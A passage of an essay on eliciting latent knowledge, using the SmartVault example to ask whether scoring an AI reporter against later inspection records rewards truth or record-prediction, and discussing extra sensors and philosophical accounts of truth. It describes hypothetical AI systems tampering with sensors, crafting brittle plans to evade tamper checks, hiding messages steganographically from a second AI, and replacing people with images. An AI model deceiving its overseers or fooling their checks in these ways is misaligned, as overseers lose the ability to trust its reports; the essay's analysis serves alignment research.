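| 5 | 45 | 77.5% | 0.0045 | 0.0155 |
| No limit | 40 | 80% | 0.0040 | 0.0160 |

One extra month of waiting is enough for truth to score better than present belief. Further waiting reduces the direct translator's loss, but never below 0.004, because the log always lists the 40 traceless thefts as "present". A record predictor that correctly predicts what will come to light by each deadline has a loss of 0 in every row. Its answers change with the deadline, even though the question is about a fixed moment. For a theft that will come to light in the fourth month, it answers "present" under a three-month deadline and "missing" under a five-month one.

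Delay can also cause mistakes in the other direction. If an ordinary burglar takes the diamond two weeks after the footage ends, an inspector who arrives after a month will find it missing, although "present" was the right answer to the original question. Someone has to work out what was in the vault when the footage ended, which usually gets harder with time.

### Asking a person later

Developers could instead have a person review the case again after a month, with the inspection log and any other new evidence, and score the reporter against that person's verdict. This person should make fewer mistakes than the original watcher, as the shoppers did once they knew what they had bought. But the same derivation applies, with R now standing for the later verdict, so the best-scoring answer is the probability that the later person will say "yes".

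A reporter can produce that answer by predicting the evidence that will have turned up, then working out what someone would conclude from it. This makes it a human simulator for a better-informed human. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises the same worry about showing the human extra sensors. The reporter could predict all the readings and output what a person would infer from them, which need not take much more computation than simulating a person without the extra sensors. It doesn't need to know exactly what evidence the person will have, since it can predict what a sensor would show and imagine giving them that reading.

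Asking again after a year, or appointing a panel of experts, gives the reporter a more careful judge to imitate. Each improvement removes some errors that the reporter would otherwise copy, so a reporter that simulates a very well-informed judge would be useful. But it would still answer "present" after a theft if that judge could find no evidence of it.

### Mistaken labels in training

A simulator scores better by copying any systematic error in the labels, so Christiano and colleagues write that the training data must, in a sense, contain no systematic errors. They note that some writers see this as the core of the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* that the best possible classifier of a person's labels will always work by modeling that person.

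They propose several remedies, some of which work better than others when answers are scored against later records. One is a more forgiving loss, in which someone compares the reporter's answer with an alternative and the reporter loses a point only if its answer is unambiguously worse. This stops a simulator from gaining by copying a labeller's arbitrary choices. It does little when a theft goes undiscovered because an inspector looked at a convincing fake and wrote "present". The correct answer, "missing", then looks unambiguously wrong, so a reporter that gives it loses a point.

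Another remedy is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. The labeller can then decline to judge doubtful cases, so that training uses only confident judgments. In the vault, a critic might point out that nobody has tested the stone. This could remove some of the most damaging entries, and Christiano and colleagues think finding such problems should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both events and people's judgments of them. They concede that a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make a person doubt anything, but they hope that methods for keeping the critics honest would prevent this.

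They also consider training methods that need less data. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach an honest reporter, they think training can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. In the invented example, when three-quarters of the thefts have come to light, 50 of the 10,000 log entries are still wrong. That error rate, 1 in 200, is at least fifty times too high.

Still, Christiano and colleagues point out that a few wrong labels need not lead training to the record predictor. If a training method favoured the direct translator when every label was correct, it would still do so with a small enough number of wrong labels. It's therefore worth shrinking the record predictor's scoring advantage, even though waiting longer never eliminates it. A bias towards the direct translator might outweigh an advantage of 0.0001 but not one of 0.005. Nobody has measured how strong the bias would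 have to be.

### Correcting for the errors

Ferro instead proposes correcting the score. If developers know how often the record is wrong, they can adjust the losses so that the average is what it would have been had they scored against the truth. Naveau and Bessac propose a less noisy version, which replaces the loss with the expected loss against the truth, given the record. This also requires knowing how common each true outcome is.

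Ferro's approach is easy to apply to the vaults. At 75% exposure, 150 of the 200 thefts are discovered and 50 are not. The direct translator gets a loss of 1 for answering "missing" on each undiscovered theft. To compensate, the corrected score gives a confident "missing" a loss of −1/3 whenever the log also reads "missing". The translator's total loss over the thefts is then 150 × (−1/3) + 50 × 1 = 0, the same as if the developers had known about every theft. The record predictor that knows only the exposure rate now does worse than the direct translator.

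But the correction assumes that thefts are exposed by chance, so it doesn't work against a record predictor that can foresee which ones will be exposed. On each of the 150 exposed thefts, that predictor's loss is −1/3. On the other 50 it answers "present", which agrees with the log, so its loss is 0. Its mean corrected loss is −0.005, compared with 0 for the direct translator.

A closely related problem in statistics is positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive cases are labelled and the remaining cases, which may be positive or negative, are not. Here a theft is a positive case and a log entry of "missing" is the label. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) explains that a classifier that treats the labels as the truth learns the chance that a case is labelled rather than the intended chance that it is positive.

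*Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the standard correction. If every positive case has the same chance of being labeled, one can divide the predicted probability of a label by that chance to get the probability that the case is positive. Suppose the exposure rate is 0.75 and a record predictor puts 0.75 on "missing" for a theft. Dividing gives a probability of 1 that the theft happened, which is correct. Under these conditions, one can recover the truth from records even though they leave out a quarter of the thefts.

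But developers would need to know the rate, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains why they can't work it out from the labels alone. A log of 150 thefts could come from an inspector who exposed 75% of 200 thefts, 25% of 600, or all of 150. Methods for estimating the rate add an assumption, and they all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low labelling rate rather than to a shortage of positive cases.

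The chance of exposure would also have to be the same for every theft. The survey describes a more realistic pattern, in which the clearest positive cases are the most likely to be labeled. In the vault, these would be the clumsy thefts, but the SmartVault's search for reassuring footage finds less obvious ones.

### Scoring only the exposed cases

Developers could leave out the doubtful cases and score the reporter only on episodes where they have since learned what happened. Those episodes would need to include some vaults where a laboratory has confirmed that the diamond is genuine. If developers used only the exposed thefts, a reporter that always answered "missing" would get a perfect score. Adding every vault logged as "present" would bring back the undiscovered thefts with the wrong label.

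Suppose they have 1,000 of these and the 150 exposed thefts. The present-day human simulator gets all the thefts wrong, for a mean loss of about 0.13, while the direct translator has a loss of 0. This is the best case for later observation, because the losses clearly rule out present belief and no wrong label penalizes an honest answer.

The record predictor that puts 0.25 on "present" for every theft now does slightly worse than the direct translator, because it was forecasting the log for all 10,000 episodes. A reporter trained on the selected cases can learn to forecast the log for those cases, where the entry for every theft is "missing". That reporter also scores 0, as does the record predictor that predicts exposure.

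The selection leaves out exactly the episodes where the truth and the record differ, so a reporter that states the truth and one that predicts the record get the same score. The training data doesn't show what either should do with a theft that nobody will discover. Having a trusted operator stage such thefts doesn't separate the two reporters, because the operator's note of what happened is also a record, and a reporter that predicts the note also gets a perfect score. The result then depends on which of the two reporters training tends to produce.

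## Whether more sensors and new experiments remove the problem

Staged thefts can't separate truth from the record, but developers could still try to discover more of the real thefts. Several readers of the ELK report proposed extra sensors and experiments for this purpose. Paul Christiano responded in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, written for the Alignment Research Center. He saw two hopes behind the proposals. One was that if an AI tampers with one sensor, another sensor or a later experiment might show that something is wrong. The other was that people might recognize hidden tampering if it resembles tampering they can see.

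### Arguing from the worst case

ARC treats this kind of research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world in which that method produces a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers, even though the predictor has the information needed to answer correctly. The burden of proof is on the builder, so the breaker does not have to show that such a world is likely.

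The Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano likewise claims only that the failures he describes are possible. He says it would be interesting to look for the most probable failures and estimate their probability, but he does not attempt it.

Contestants had to propose a method that would work in a world with nine unfavourable properties, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent. Three of the properties concern tampering. The predictor predicts tampering from a plan that looks innocent to people. Once the tampering is complete, there may be no further action that reveals it. The actions leading to it may also bear no recognizable resemblance to those that lead to detectable tampering.

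A method that fails in a hypothetical worst case may still work well on real systems, so a counterexample is much weaker evidence against it than an observed failure. The worst case is still useful to consider because a method that works there doesn't rely on guesses about how future AI systems will represent the world.

### Held-out sensors

John Maxwell, one of the readers Christiano was answering, suggested a second sensor on a closed circuit that the AI's model of the vault does not include. Suppose this sensor is a set of scales under the pedestal. The AI searches only for reassuring camera footage, so it gains nothing by fooling the scales. Developers who secretly read the scales could find out whether the AI was protecting the diamond.

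Christiano considers a version in which people see the extra readings before they label the answers. He objects that a human simulator can predict those readings too. He adds that the AI might find the extra sensor easily, by noticing it or by inferring from the developers' past behavior where they would have put it.

Maxwell replied that the developers control what data the AI gets. If they collect all of it before installing the scales, and leave out information about their own past actions, the AI seems unlikely to plan around those scales. He also sketched a way to use the scales in training, which he called half-baked. Developers would train a reporter on examples in which the scales contradict the camera and are right, so that it learns to rely on them. When choosing plans, they would replace the readings with a fixed recording of an uneventful day, so no plan could score better by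 fooling the scales. One weakness is that the recording contains no information about the plan under review, so a plan that fools only the camera can still score well. The real scales would still be useful afterwards as a check.

Another reader objected that developers can safely use such a check only once, and Maxwell agreed. Suppose, for illustration, that 85% of possible designs produce an AI that fools only the camera, 5% produce one that fools both sensors, and 10% produce one that protects the diamond. A design that passes the check then has a two-in-three chance of being good. If developers drew designs at random until one passed, that chance would stay the same however many failed first. But repeated failures suggest that the whole approach tends to produce tampering, and developers who keep adjusting a design until the scales read normally may end up with an AI that fools the scales.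 A third participant thought the check would become less reliable only gradually, and that several layers of hidden sensors would slow this further.

### Sensors that nobody built

Maxwell next proposed predicting the readings of sensors that don't exist. Developers would place a real sensor at random many times and train a model to predict its reading from six numbers giving its position and orientation. The model could then predict what a sensor would show at any spot in the vault. Maxwell imagined extending this to sensors described in words, including kinds that nobody can yet make. An AI could search for a "pivotal" sensor, one whose predicted reading would change a person's verdict from "protected" to "stolen".

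Christiano's first worry is that the model learned to predict records only from real sensors. A sensor that does not exist has no record to predict, so if the model can tell that a described sensor is not real, it may treat the description as evidence that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict accordingly. It could instead assume that the sensor exists despite strong evidence to the contrary, but Christiano points out that this might also lead to very strange predictions.

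Maxwell countered that developers can train the model to answer the intended question by doctoring the data. They film the vault without a microphone, then install one and repeat the same camera movement. The model has to predict the microphone's recording from the first film, so it scores worse if it treats the microphone as absent. In his tampering example, a robot arm damages a microphone so that it can't pick up footsteps, the developers replace it with an identical one, and somebody walks past. They join the recordings as if they came from one microphone, so the model has to predict footsteps that the damaged microphone would have missed.

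Christiano answered that the model might learn to predict whatever process the developers used to make the data. Maxwell's method seems to give a reasonable answer to the worry about absent sensors, at least for ordinary instruments like microphones, because developers can get the right recording from a real one. It helps much less with a theft that no available instrument can detect, because the developers have no correct reading to put into the data.

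Christiano's second worry would apply even to perfect predictions. Suppose the AI has secretly built many tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with fakes. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines imitate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. In a more realistic version, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. It would have tampered with an additional camera too, so a model that predicts false footage from that camera may be correct about what the camera would have shown.

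Another early prizewinner objected that the machines have to start somewhere, so a small enough sensor in the right place should detect them before they spread, and that the kinds of physical signal to cover are limited. The prizewinner proposed having an AI search for the combination of readings most likely to make people reject a plan, with an explanation of under five pages for a committee to check. This is a strong reply to an attack that builds up gradually, but a weaker one to an attack that finds and fools each sensor as it comes within reach. The discussion did not establish whether the second kind of attack is physically possible.

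### Experiments after the fact

People could also investigate after the AI has acted. An AI assistant might help them build an X-ray machine, which would show that the room was empty, although they had believed it contained a diamond.

This fails if the AI has also compromised the instruments that record the experiment, and no further action can repair them. Christiano compares this to the "delusion box" in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined giving agents modelled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, a device that let them change their own inputs however they chose. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that maximizes reward would use the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains that the agent gets a constant reward of 1 with the box and an average below 1 without it. Ring and Orseau argued that agents that seek a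 goal or seek to predict their inputs would also use the box, but that agents that seek knowledge would not consistently do so. *Model-based Utility Functions* cautions that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

Ring and Orseau's agents delude themselves, but in the vault the AI deludes the inspectors. Whatever sensors the inspectors build, they see only the readings the AI has arranged. The AI might also have compromised the equipment for a new experiment, so that the inspectors see something quite different from what was supposed to happen.

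Inspectors could use the same sensors and actuators that the AI relies on, so that corrupting them would seem to damage the AI's own ability to act. Christiano replies that the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself and no longer need the originals. It may also hide the information it needs in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video, or be willing to tamper even if this somewhat reduces its abilities.

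*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called for test environments in which a delusion box arises naturally, such as a physics simulation where an agent can alter the light around it. Unlike a worst-case argument, such tests could show how often trained agents find the box and which training methods keep them from doing so.

An experiment can also involve tampering. An AI asked for an experiment that would expose tampering might propose one that creates convincing signs of it in a vault where none had occurred. If the AI can do this in any vault, an alarming result is not evidence of earlier tampering. Developers could allow only actions simple enough for people to understand, but then a human experimenter would have to detect tampering by a very powerful manipulator using only those actions.

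Christiano considers a more promising rule, which counts the steps needed to produce an alarming result. Exposing existing tampering might take fewer steps than creating it from scratch. To show how this could fail, he supposes that tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo, so a simple attempt of 200 steps can be undone in 10. An AI could keep tampering until undoing the work took longer than a fresh attempt, and its vault would look safer than an untouched one.

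| Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo it | Steps for a fresh simple attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2,100 | 200 | 200 |
| 3,100 | 300 | 200 |

The post claims that 1,100 steps of tampering are enough, but undoing that much tampering takes only 100 steps, half as long as a fresh 200-step attempt. Undoing takes longer than a fresh attempt only after more than 2,100 steps of tampering. An earlier version of the post had "less" where it now has "more". The earlier wording matched the numbers but contradicted the argument. A reader suggested the change, which removed the contradiction but introduced the numerical error.

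Even with the larger figure, an AI that works long enough can get past the rule if the time needed to undo tampering keeps growing. But a rule that flags any vault where fewer than 200 steps produce an alarming result would catch every attempt of fewer than 2,100 steps. Escaping detection would take the AI more than ten times as long as a simple attempt, which could matter a good deal in practice.

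Some contestants in the Alignment Research Center's ELK prize proposed training a model on the judgments of people given more and more time for scientific inquiry, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. *ELK prize results* objects that the model could instead learn to imitate someone a little more careful than anyone in the training data. Training on the trusted operator's labels has the same weakness.

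### Resemblance to visible tampering

The other hope was that people might recognize hidden tampering because it resembles tampering that is easy to see. To feed a camera false footage, an AI presumably has to specify what the footage should show. A small change to that specification could make the footage show something physically impossible, such as a diamond floating in mid-air. People would then know that the plan interferes with the camera, even if they did not know how. They could also interrupt a plan partway through, while the sensors still work, and look for signs that tampering is about to happen.

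Christiano's counterexample is a plan so brittle that any small change stops the tampering. His extreme case uses a hash, a short code that is computed from a longer piece of data and changes if the data does. The AI's first action is to install a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions have a particular hash. Changing action 34,279 should make the hidden tampering visible, but instead the device disables the AI and nobody sees any tampering.

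An AI is unlikely to do this by accident. Christiano's more realistic case is a chaotic environment, where a different action at step 17 changes what is possible at step 140. The AI has to prepare early for what it will do later, so the hidden and visible versions may differ from the beginning. They might look quite different to people but still be similar in some abstract way that an AI could recognize.

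This matters even if brittle plans are rare. When developers reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, the only tampering plans left are those that don't resemble it, and a powerful search through many plans could find them.

### Rewarding answers that help another AI

Many entrants to ARC's contest, which received 197 proposals, looked for a different way to use future observations. In the largest group of prizewinning entries, from sixteen people or teams, the reporter's reward depended on how much its answers helped a second AI.

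Two vaults, one safe and one robbed, could produce identical footage, and only a direct translator would tell them apart. Developers might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that fit the footage.

Random answers shouldn't be very useful, so the contestants proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI. In most entries, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's internal activations from the reporter's answers. In others, it predicts future observations or performs a physical task such as defending the sensors. If someone had robbed the vault, a direct translator would tell the second AI, which should help with all of these tasks. The idea is most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power and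 can't easily extract information from disguised answers.

ARC objects that a reporter could use steganography, which means hiding a message inside an apparently ordinary communication. The reporter could send information through its choice of wording. When people don't know the answer to a question, it could also choose "yes" or "no" according to a code that the second AI has learned to read.

Such a code can carry more information than true answers do. Suppose there are 20 independent questions of this kind, and the right answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. Together, the right answers carry only about 9.4 bits, because most of them are easy to guess. A code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often carries 20 bits. If the reward depends on how well the second AI predicts the later footage, the reporter can do best by using its answers to encode a forecast of the footage, whatever the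 questions were about.

Contestants tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers, removing differences in wording, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. These measures make a code much harder to compute. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the reporter could describe a consistent but imaginary world and hide the message in its details. For example, it might invent events on the dark side of the moon, which have no bearing on the other answers. Developers can avoid asking about the moon, but when tampering is possible, the observations always leave some relevant details unsettled, including whether tampering took place. ARC admitted that hiding information this way may not be feasible, so it awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make the extra pessimistic assumption that it is.

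A similar proposal was to reward answers that help a person predict future video, but this can favour the human simulator. Suppose a robber has replaced the diamond with a fake that will pass every inspection. An owner who is told that the diamond is safe will correctly predict that the inspector's log will read "present". An owner who is told that it was stolen, but doesn't know about the fake, will wrongly predict "missing". Rewarding answers that help with predictions would therefore penalise the honest reporter, for the same reason that scoring its answers against the log would.

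### The practical case for more checks

Extra sensors can still help, despite these counterexamples. Suppose 10,000 plans produce equally reassuring camera footage, but only 1,000 protect the diamond and the other 9,000 involve tampering. A plan chosen at random has a 10% chance of protecting the diamond. If people also check accurately predicted readings from a second sensor that exposes 90% of the tampering plans, 900 tampering plans remain and the chance rises to 53%. A third sensor that independently exposes 90% of the tampering plans raises it to 92%, and a fourth raises it to 99%.

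Those figures change if some plans can fool every sensor. With 90 such plans among the 9,000, the chance of choosing a good plan cannot exceed 92%, however many sensors the developers add. It will be lower if the search favours these plans. The improvement from 10% to almost 92% is still very valuable, but ARC's method is not designed to measure it, because a single plan that fools every sensor is enough for a counterexample.

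When developers score answers against later records, adding checks also raises the exposure rate. This helps true answers outscore answers that reflect present belief, and it reduces the record predictor's advantage but doesn't remove it.

More checks also make tampering harder, because fooling a camera, a set of scales and a visitor with an X-ray machine takes more preparation than fooling only the camera. If the sensors are hard enough to fool, protecting the diamond may be easier. Surprise inspections should help too, since the AI can't prepare for one particular moment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses agents that see their reward in only a small fraction of episodes and can request it where it would be most useful for learning, which would save on expensive inspections. In the vault, it would be safer if the developers chose the inspections, because an AI that was tampering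 could direct the inspectors elsewhere.

The protection from tougher sensors may not last, since stopping more capable attackers will take stronger defences. It is also worrying if an AI refrains from tampering only because the sensors are too hard to fool. ARC focuses mostly on cases where nobody can prevent tampering, so it gave little attention to proposals for tougher sensors.

ARC suspected that better data alone would not solve ELK, and that training would probably also have to reward or penalize something about the model's internal structure. Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Error-free sensors would therefore not guarantee an honest reporter. The theorem does not settle whether they would make one likely, and experiments on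 that question are still at an early stage. In the closest ones so far, researchers trained detectors on several measurements of the same event.

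## Whether an error that no later observation reveals still matters

Suppose the developers install every sensor they can afford and a few thefts still never come to light. One response is that these thefts don't matter. The owner goes on enjoying the stone on the pedestal, no inspector ever writes "missing", and it is hard to say what the owner has lost. On this view, a reporter that predicts the log perfectly is good enough, because nobody would ever notice its mistakes.

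Philosophers have defended similar-sounding claims since at least the 1870s, but "future observations" can mean several things. *Actual records* are those people will make. *Possible records* are those somebody could have made, for example by testing the stone. *Ideal records* are those an inquirer with unlimited time and good instruments would make. A score uses only actual records, while the philosophers' arguments mostly concern possible and ideal ones.

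### Peirce's diamond

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Peirce proposed that we clarify an idea by listing the effects we expect its object to have that could conceivably matter in practice. He held that our idea of the object consists entirely of our idea of those effects. On this basis he called it "senseless jargon" to say, as Catholic doctrine does, that the wine of the Mass becomes blood while keeping all the sensible qualities of wine. By the same reasoning, a substitute that behaved like a diamond in every possible test would be a diamond.

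Peirce also discussed a diamond that forms inside a cotton cushion and stays there, untouched, until it burns up. He said that calling this diamond soft would be an awkward way of speaking but not a false one. This passage supports the owner who doesn't mind more than any other in the essay, because it seems to make hardness depend on someone actually testing it. By 1905 Peirce had rejected this view and held that the diamond had been hard all along, because it would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried.

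Other parts of the 1878 essay already pointed that way. Peirce wrote that whether two habits of action are the same depends on how they would lead us to act in any circumstances that might occur, however improbable. He conceded that it makes very little difference whether we call a stone on the dark ocean floor brilliant, but added that the stone "may be fished up tomorrow".

Peirce's account of truth is even less help to someone who relies on actual records. He defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He allowed that human perversity might make everyone accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts. But he held that this would not make the claim true, because the true opinion is the one another species would eventually reach if it investigated for long enough. So even a log that records the diamond as present until the end of human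 history doesn't make it present.

Peirce anticipated an objection about forgotten details of history, lost books and buried secrets. He replied that it is unphilosophical to suppose that any meaningful question would resist investigation carried far enough, and pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of. His hope is reasonable, but evidence can disappear. If the thief burns the diamond and the last traces disperse, investigators may have nothing left to examine, however long they have. Peirce's definition then seems to leave no truth about whether the theft took place, which is hard to accept when the thief saw it happen.

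Lost evidence is less of a problem for Hilary Putnam's version. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he proposed that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to frictionless planes, which nobody can build but physicists can approximate. For the vault, good conditions would presumably mean standing in the room at the right moment with enough light and some way to test the stone. An owner watching doctored footage is far from those conditions, so the owner's belief can be false even if nothing ever contradicts it. Putnam later gave up this theory of truth.

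### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, doesn't define truth in terms of observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes his view, constructive empiricism, which holds that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable phenomena are all true. On this view, someone can take full advantage of a theory while believing only that it is empirically adequate. Believing the rest adds risk, and van Fraassen denies that someone who has accepted some risk might as well accept more.

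In his best-known example, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. No evidence could favour either answer, and a physicist can use the theory without choosing between them.

A missing diamond is different because somebody in the room could have seen the robber leave with it. A theory that places the diamond in the vault is wrong about something observable, so it isn't empirically adequate, whether or not anyone looked. Van Fraassen's definition, quoted in *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020), concerns the structures that experimental and measurement reports *can* describe, including much that no report will ever mention.

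Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes data equivalence, in which two theories fit the same data, from the much stronger relation of empirical equivalence, in which they share every observational consequence. "The diamond is safe" and "a robber swapped it for a fake" may fit all the data anyone ever collects, but they are not empirically equivalent. Worrall argues that one can always invent a rival theory that fits the same data, and that this gives no reason to think the rival is equally well supported.

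| Situation | Does an actual record show it? | Could somebody have observed it? | Would an ideal inquirer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fake stone that nobody tests | No | Yes, by testing the stone | Yes |
| A theft whose traces all disappear | No | Yes, by being in the room at the time | Only by starting before the traces are gone |
| A constant motion of the whole universe, in Newton's physics | No | No | No |

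Only the last row describes a difference that no observation could show. A score based on actual records can't distinguish that case from the other two.

### When new instruments arrive

It is also risky to say that a theft will never come to light. In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that whether two theories are observationally equivalent depends on what is known at the time. Singh's 2022 seminar presentation, *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out the paper's three premises. First, what counts as observable changes with the available science and technology. Second, a theory usually yields predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, such as those about how an instrument works. Third, those assumptions can change, because scientists discard some and add others. Two theories that make the same predictions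 today may therefore make different ones later.

Likewise, the claim that the diamond is in the vault doesn't imply that the log will read "present" unless the inspector looks and the test works on genuine stones. A "present" entry is good evidence of a diamond only if fakes fail the test. If jewellers later learn of a fake that passes, they have reason to doubt the old entry, and a new instrument might settle the matter thirty years after the theft. An owner who dismisses a theft as undetectable is therefore guessing about future instruments.

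But this doesn't justify scoring against the log. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two common replies to Laudan and Leplin, and both apply to the vault. One compares larger sets of beliefs that include the auxiliary assumptions. The rival to "the diamond is safe" then becomes "the diamond is gone, and whatever would have revealed this is compromised too". The other reply is that a theory may always have some rival that observation can't distinguish from it, even if the rival changes over time. New instruments may expose particular thefts, but on any scoring date there may still be others that nobody has discovered.

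Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, think that Laudan and Leplin's reasoning is essentially right but shows only that science has tools that may eventually break a tie between theories, which does not refute the problem of underdetermination. I expect that possibility to be less comforting for the SmartVault than for science. Nobody was trying to hide the composition of the stars from astronomers, whereas the SmartVault's search can select plans precisely because they leave reassuring records.

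Laudan and Leplin also argue that theories with the same observational consequences can have different amounts of support. Singh illustrates this with continental drift, the theory that every region of the earth's surface used to lie at a different latitude and longitude. It implies that regional climates have changed and that the magnetic alignment of rocks in a region differs from what it was in earlier periods. Measurements of the rocks support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. A successful prediction can also be worthless as evidence. Someone who thinks that reading scripture causes puberty in boys could make 1,000 boys read it from the age of seven and correctly predict that they would all reach puberty by sixteen.

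Reassuring footage has the same weakness, because the owner would see it whether the diamond was safe or the AI had faked the picture. But if police find that the same AI has swapped the diamonds in twenty other vaults, the owner should become much less confident that this diamond is safe, even though its footage and log are unchanged. The owner can then have good reason to believe that the diamond was swapped, even though the log will mark that answer as wrong.

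### The history behind a reassuring picture

Christiano and colleagues start from what they want to protect. They imagine a powerful AI that makes sure people look safe and appear to be living the lives they want. What matters to them is the causal history behind that appearance. In the history people would naturally assume, the AI met their needs and kept them safe, they carried on with normal lives, and working sensors recorded this. Their list of other histories that could produce the same images runs roughly as follows:

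- The data does not come from the camera.
- The camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it is pointing at a moving picture of a person.
- Machines built to look like people are standing in front of it.
- Real people are there, but they are actors trained to seem happy.
- The original people are there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

The deception shifts from the data towards the people themselves, so a sensor that exposes a false picture may not expose an actor. According to Christiano and colleagues, all these histories can look normal only because somebody did extra work. A video could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their day only because someone made it do so.

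They therefore want a reporter to distinguish different explanations of why a scene looks as it does. Suppose somebody secretly removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place. The scene still looks the same because someone chose a matching replacement, and it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to the chair. Philosophers might still argue about when a chair counts as "the same", particularly if it were replaced one tiny piece at a time.

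This test works even if the people asking have a mistaken theory. Suppose they think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and ten guests catch flu at a party. The reporter should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has something real behind it. That answer would be wrong if a bioterrorist had instead given the guests a poison that causes similar symptoms.

Christiano and colleagues also accept that some hidden differences can go unreported. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", she expects no explanation beyond chance. Christiano and colleagues would let a reporter answer "randomness" even if tiny machines in Bob's brain had influenced the choice. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", she assumes that he knows it. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and worked out the answer, the reporter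 would be wrong to say that he answered from what he learned at school. The reporter also doesn't have to decide whether an object that an AI assembled from scratch is really a strawberry, but it should be able to say that the object did not come from a strawberry plant in the ordinary way.

Like Peirce, Christiano and colleagues want to dismiss distinctions with no clear meaning. Peirce found meaning in an object's possible effects, while Christiano and colleagues also consider what the questioner already believes about the object's causes.

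### A diamond nobody misses and people who are gone

Suppose the owner dies without suspecting anything, the heirs never sell the stone, and nobody ever tests it. The theft never changed what the owner saw or felt, so the owner's error seems as harmless as an error can be. But the thief still has a diamond to sell, and the owner may have paid for years to insure a fake. If the substitute were as hard and brilliant as the original and passed every test, Peirce could say that the owner still had a diamond, though a different one. It would be reasonable to call the owner's loss very small, even if the reporter was wrong to say that nothing had happened.

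But the owner also uses the reporter's answers to choose plans. Suppose one plan is to guard the diamond, with a 10% chance of a theft that everyone will discover. Another is to steal the diamond and cover up the theft, which is certain to work. A record predictor gives "present" a probability of 0.9 under the first plan and 1 under the second, so a search that relies on it picks the theft. A direct translator gives 0.9 and 0, so the search picks the guarding plan. An owner who can tolerate an occasional unnoticed theft still has reason to avoid a system that chooses unnoticed thefts over honest protection.

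Suppose an AI has replaced everyone with convincing images, and every later record indicates that they are well, though there may be nobody left to read these records. The argument about the owner's unchanged experience no longer applies, because the people who would have had the experiences are gone.

Peirce's account does not support treating the images as good enough. He thought that even if humanity went extinct, the true opinion would still be the one that investigation would reach, and a later species could investigate what had happened to us. For Putnam, someone well placed at the time would have been justified in saying that the people were gone. Living people are observable, so a theory that says they are still there fails van Fraassen's test. Treating the images as good enough is acceptable only if nothing counts except actual records, and none of these philosophers held that view.

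The indifferent view is therefore right about some differences, such as a constant motion of the whole universe, and perhaps about a perfect substitute for a diamond. But it is badly wrong when it puts missing people in the same group because nobody will record the difference.

### Leaving hard questions to future people

A reporter that can detect that people have been replaced still can't determine what a good long-term future would be. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it may not have to, because if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hardest questions to their future selves.

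In their rough proposal, a person first judges only the next 24 hours. The AI predicts several versions of tomorrow, and the person asks what has happened to their future self in each one. For example, tomorrow's self might have eaten if the AI locks the door tonight and missed a meal if it doesn't. The person picks the version they would most trust to decide the next step, or someone else who would decide better. That delegate picks another in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI then chooses today's action by predicting how much the final delegate would like the result. It doesn't have to predict future opinions in detail, since for a long time its main tasks are to keep people safe and resources available for them.

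The plan depends on the delegates being who they appear to be. An AI that controls the images could fake a contented person and that person's choice of successor, and it would then be choosing for everyone. If, for example, each daily handover had a 0.1% chance of passing to an impostor, and impostors never handed control back, the chance that a real delegate was still in charge would be about 69% after a year and below 3% after ten. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to use the reporter to check that possible delegates "really are as they appear". Peirce's view needs a similar check in practice, because people who hope that inquiry will eventually correct their mistakes have reason to care whether the inquirers are still there.

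Asking the people in each predicted future how satisfied they are would not be enough, because an AI could do well by making them easy to please, which may be much less work than giving them what they need. Christiano and colleagues propose separating the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. The judges would question the present AI about what it predicts will happen there.

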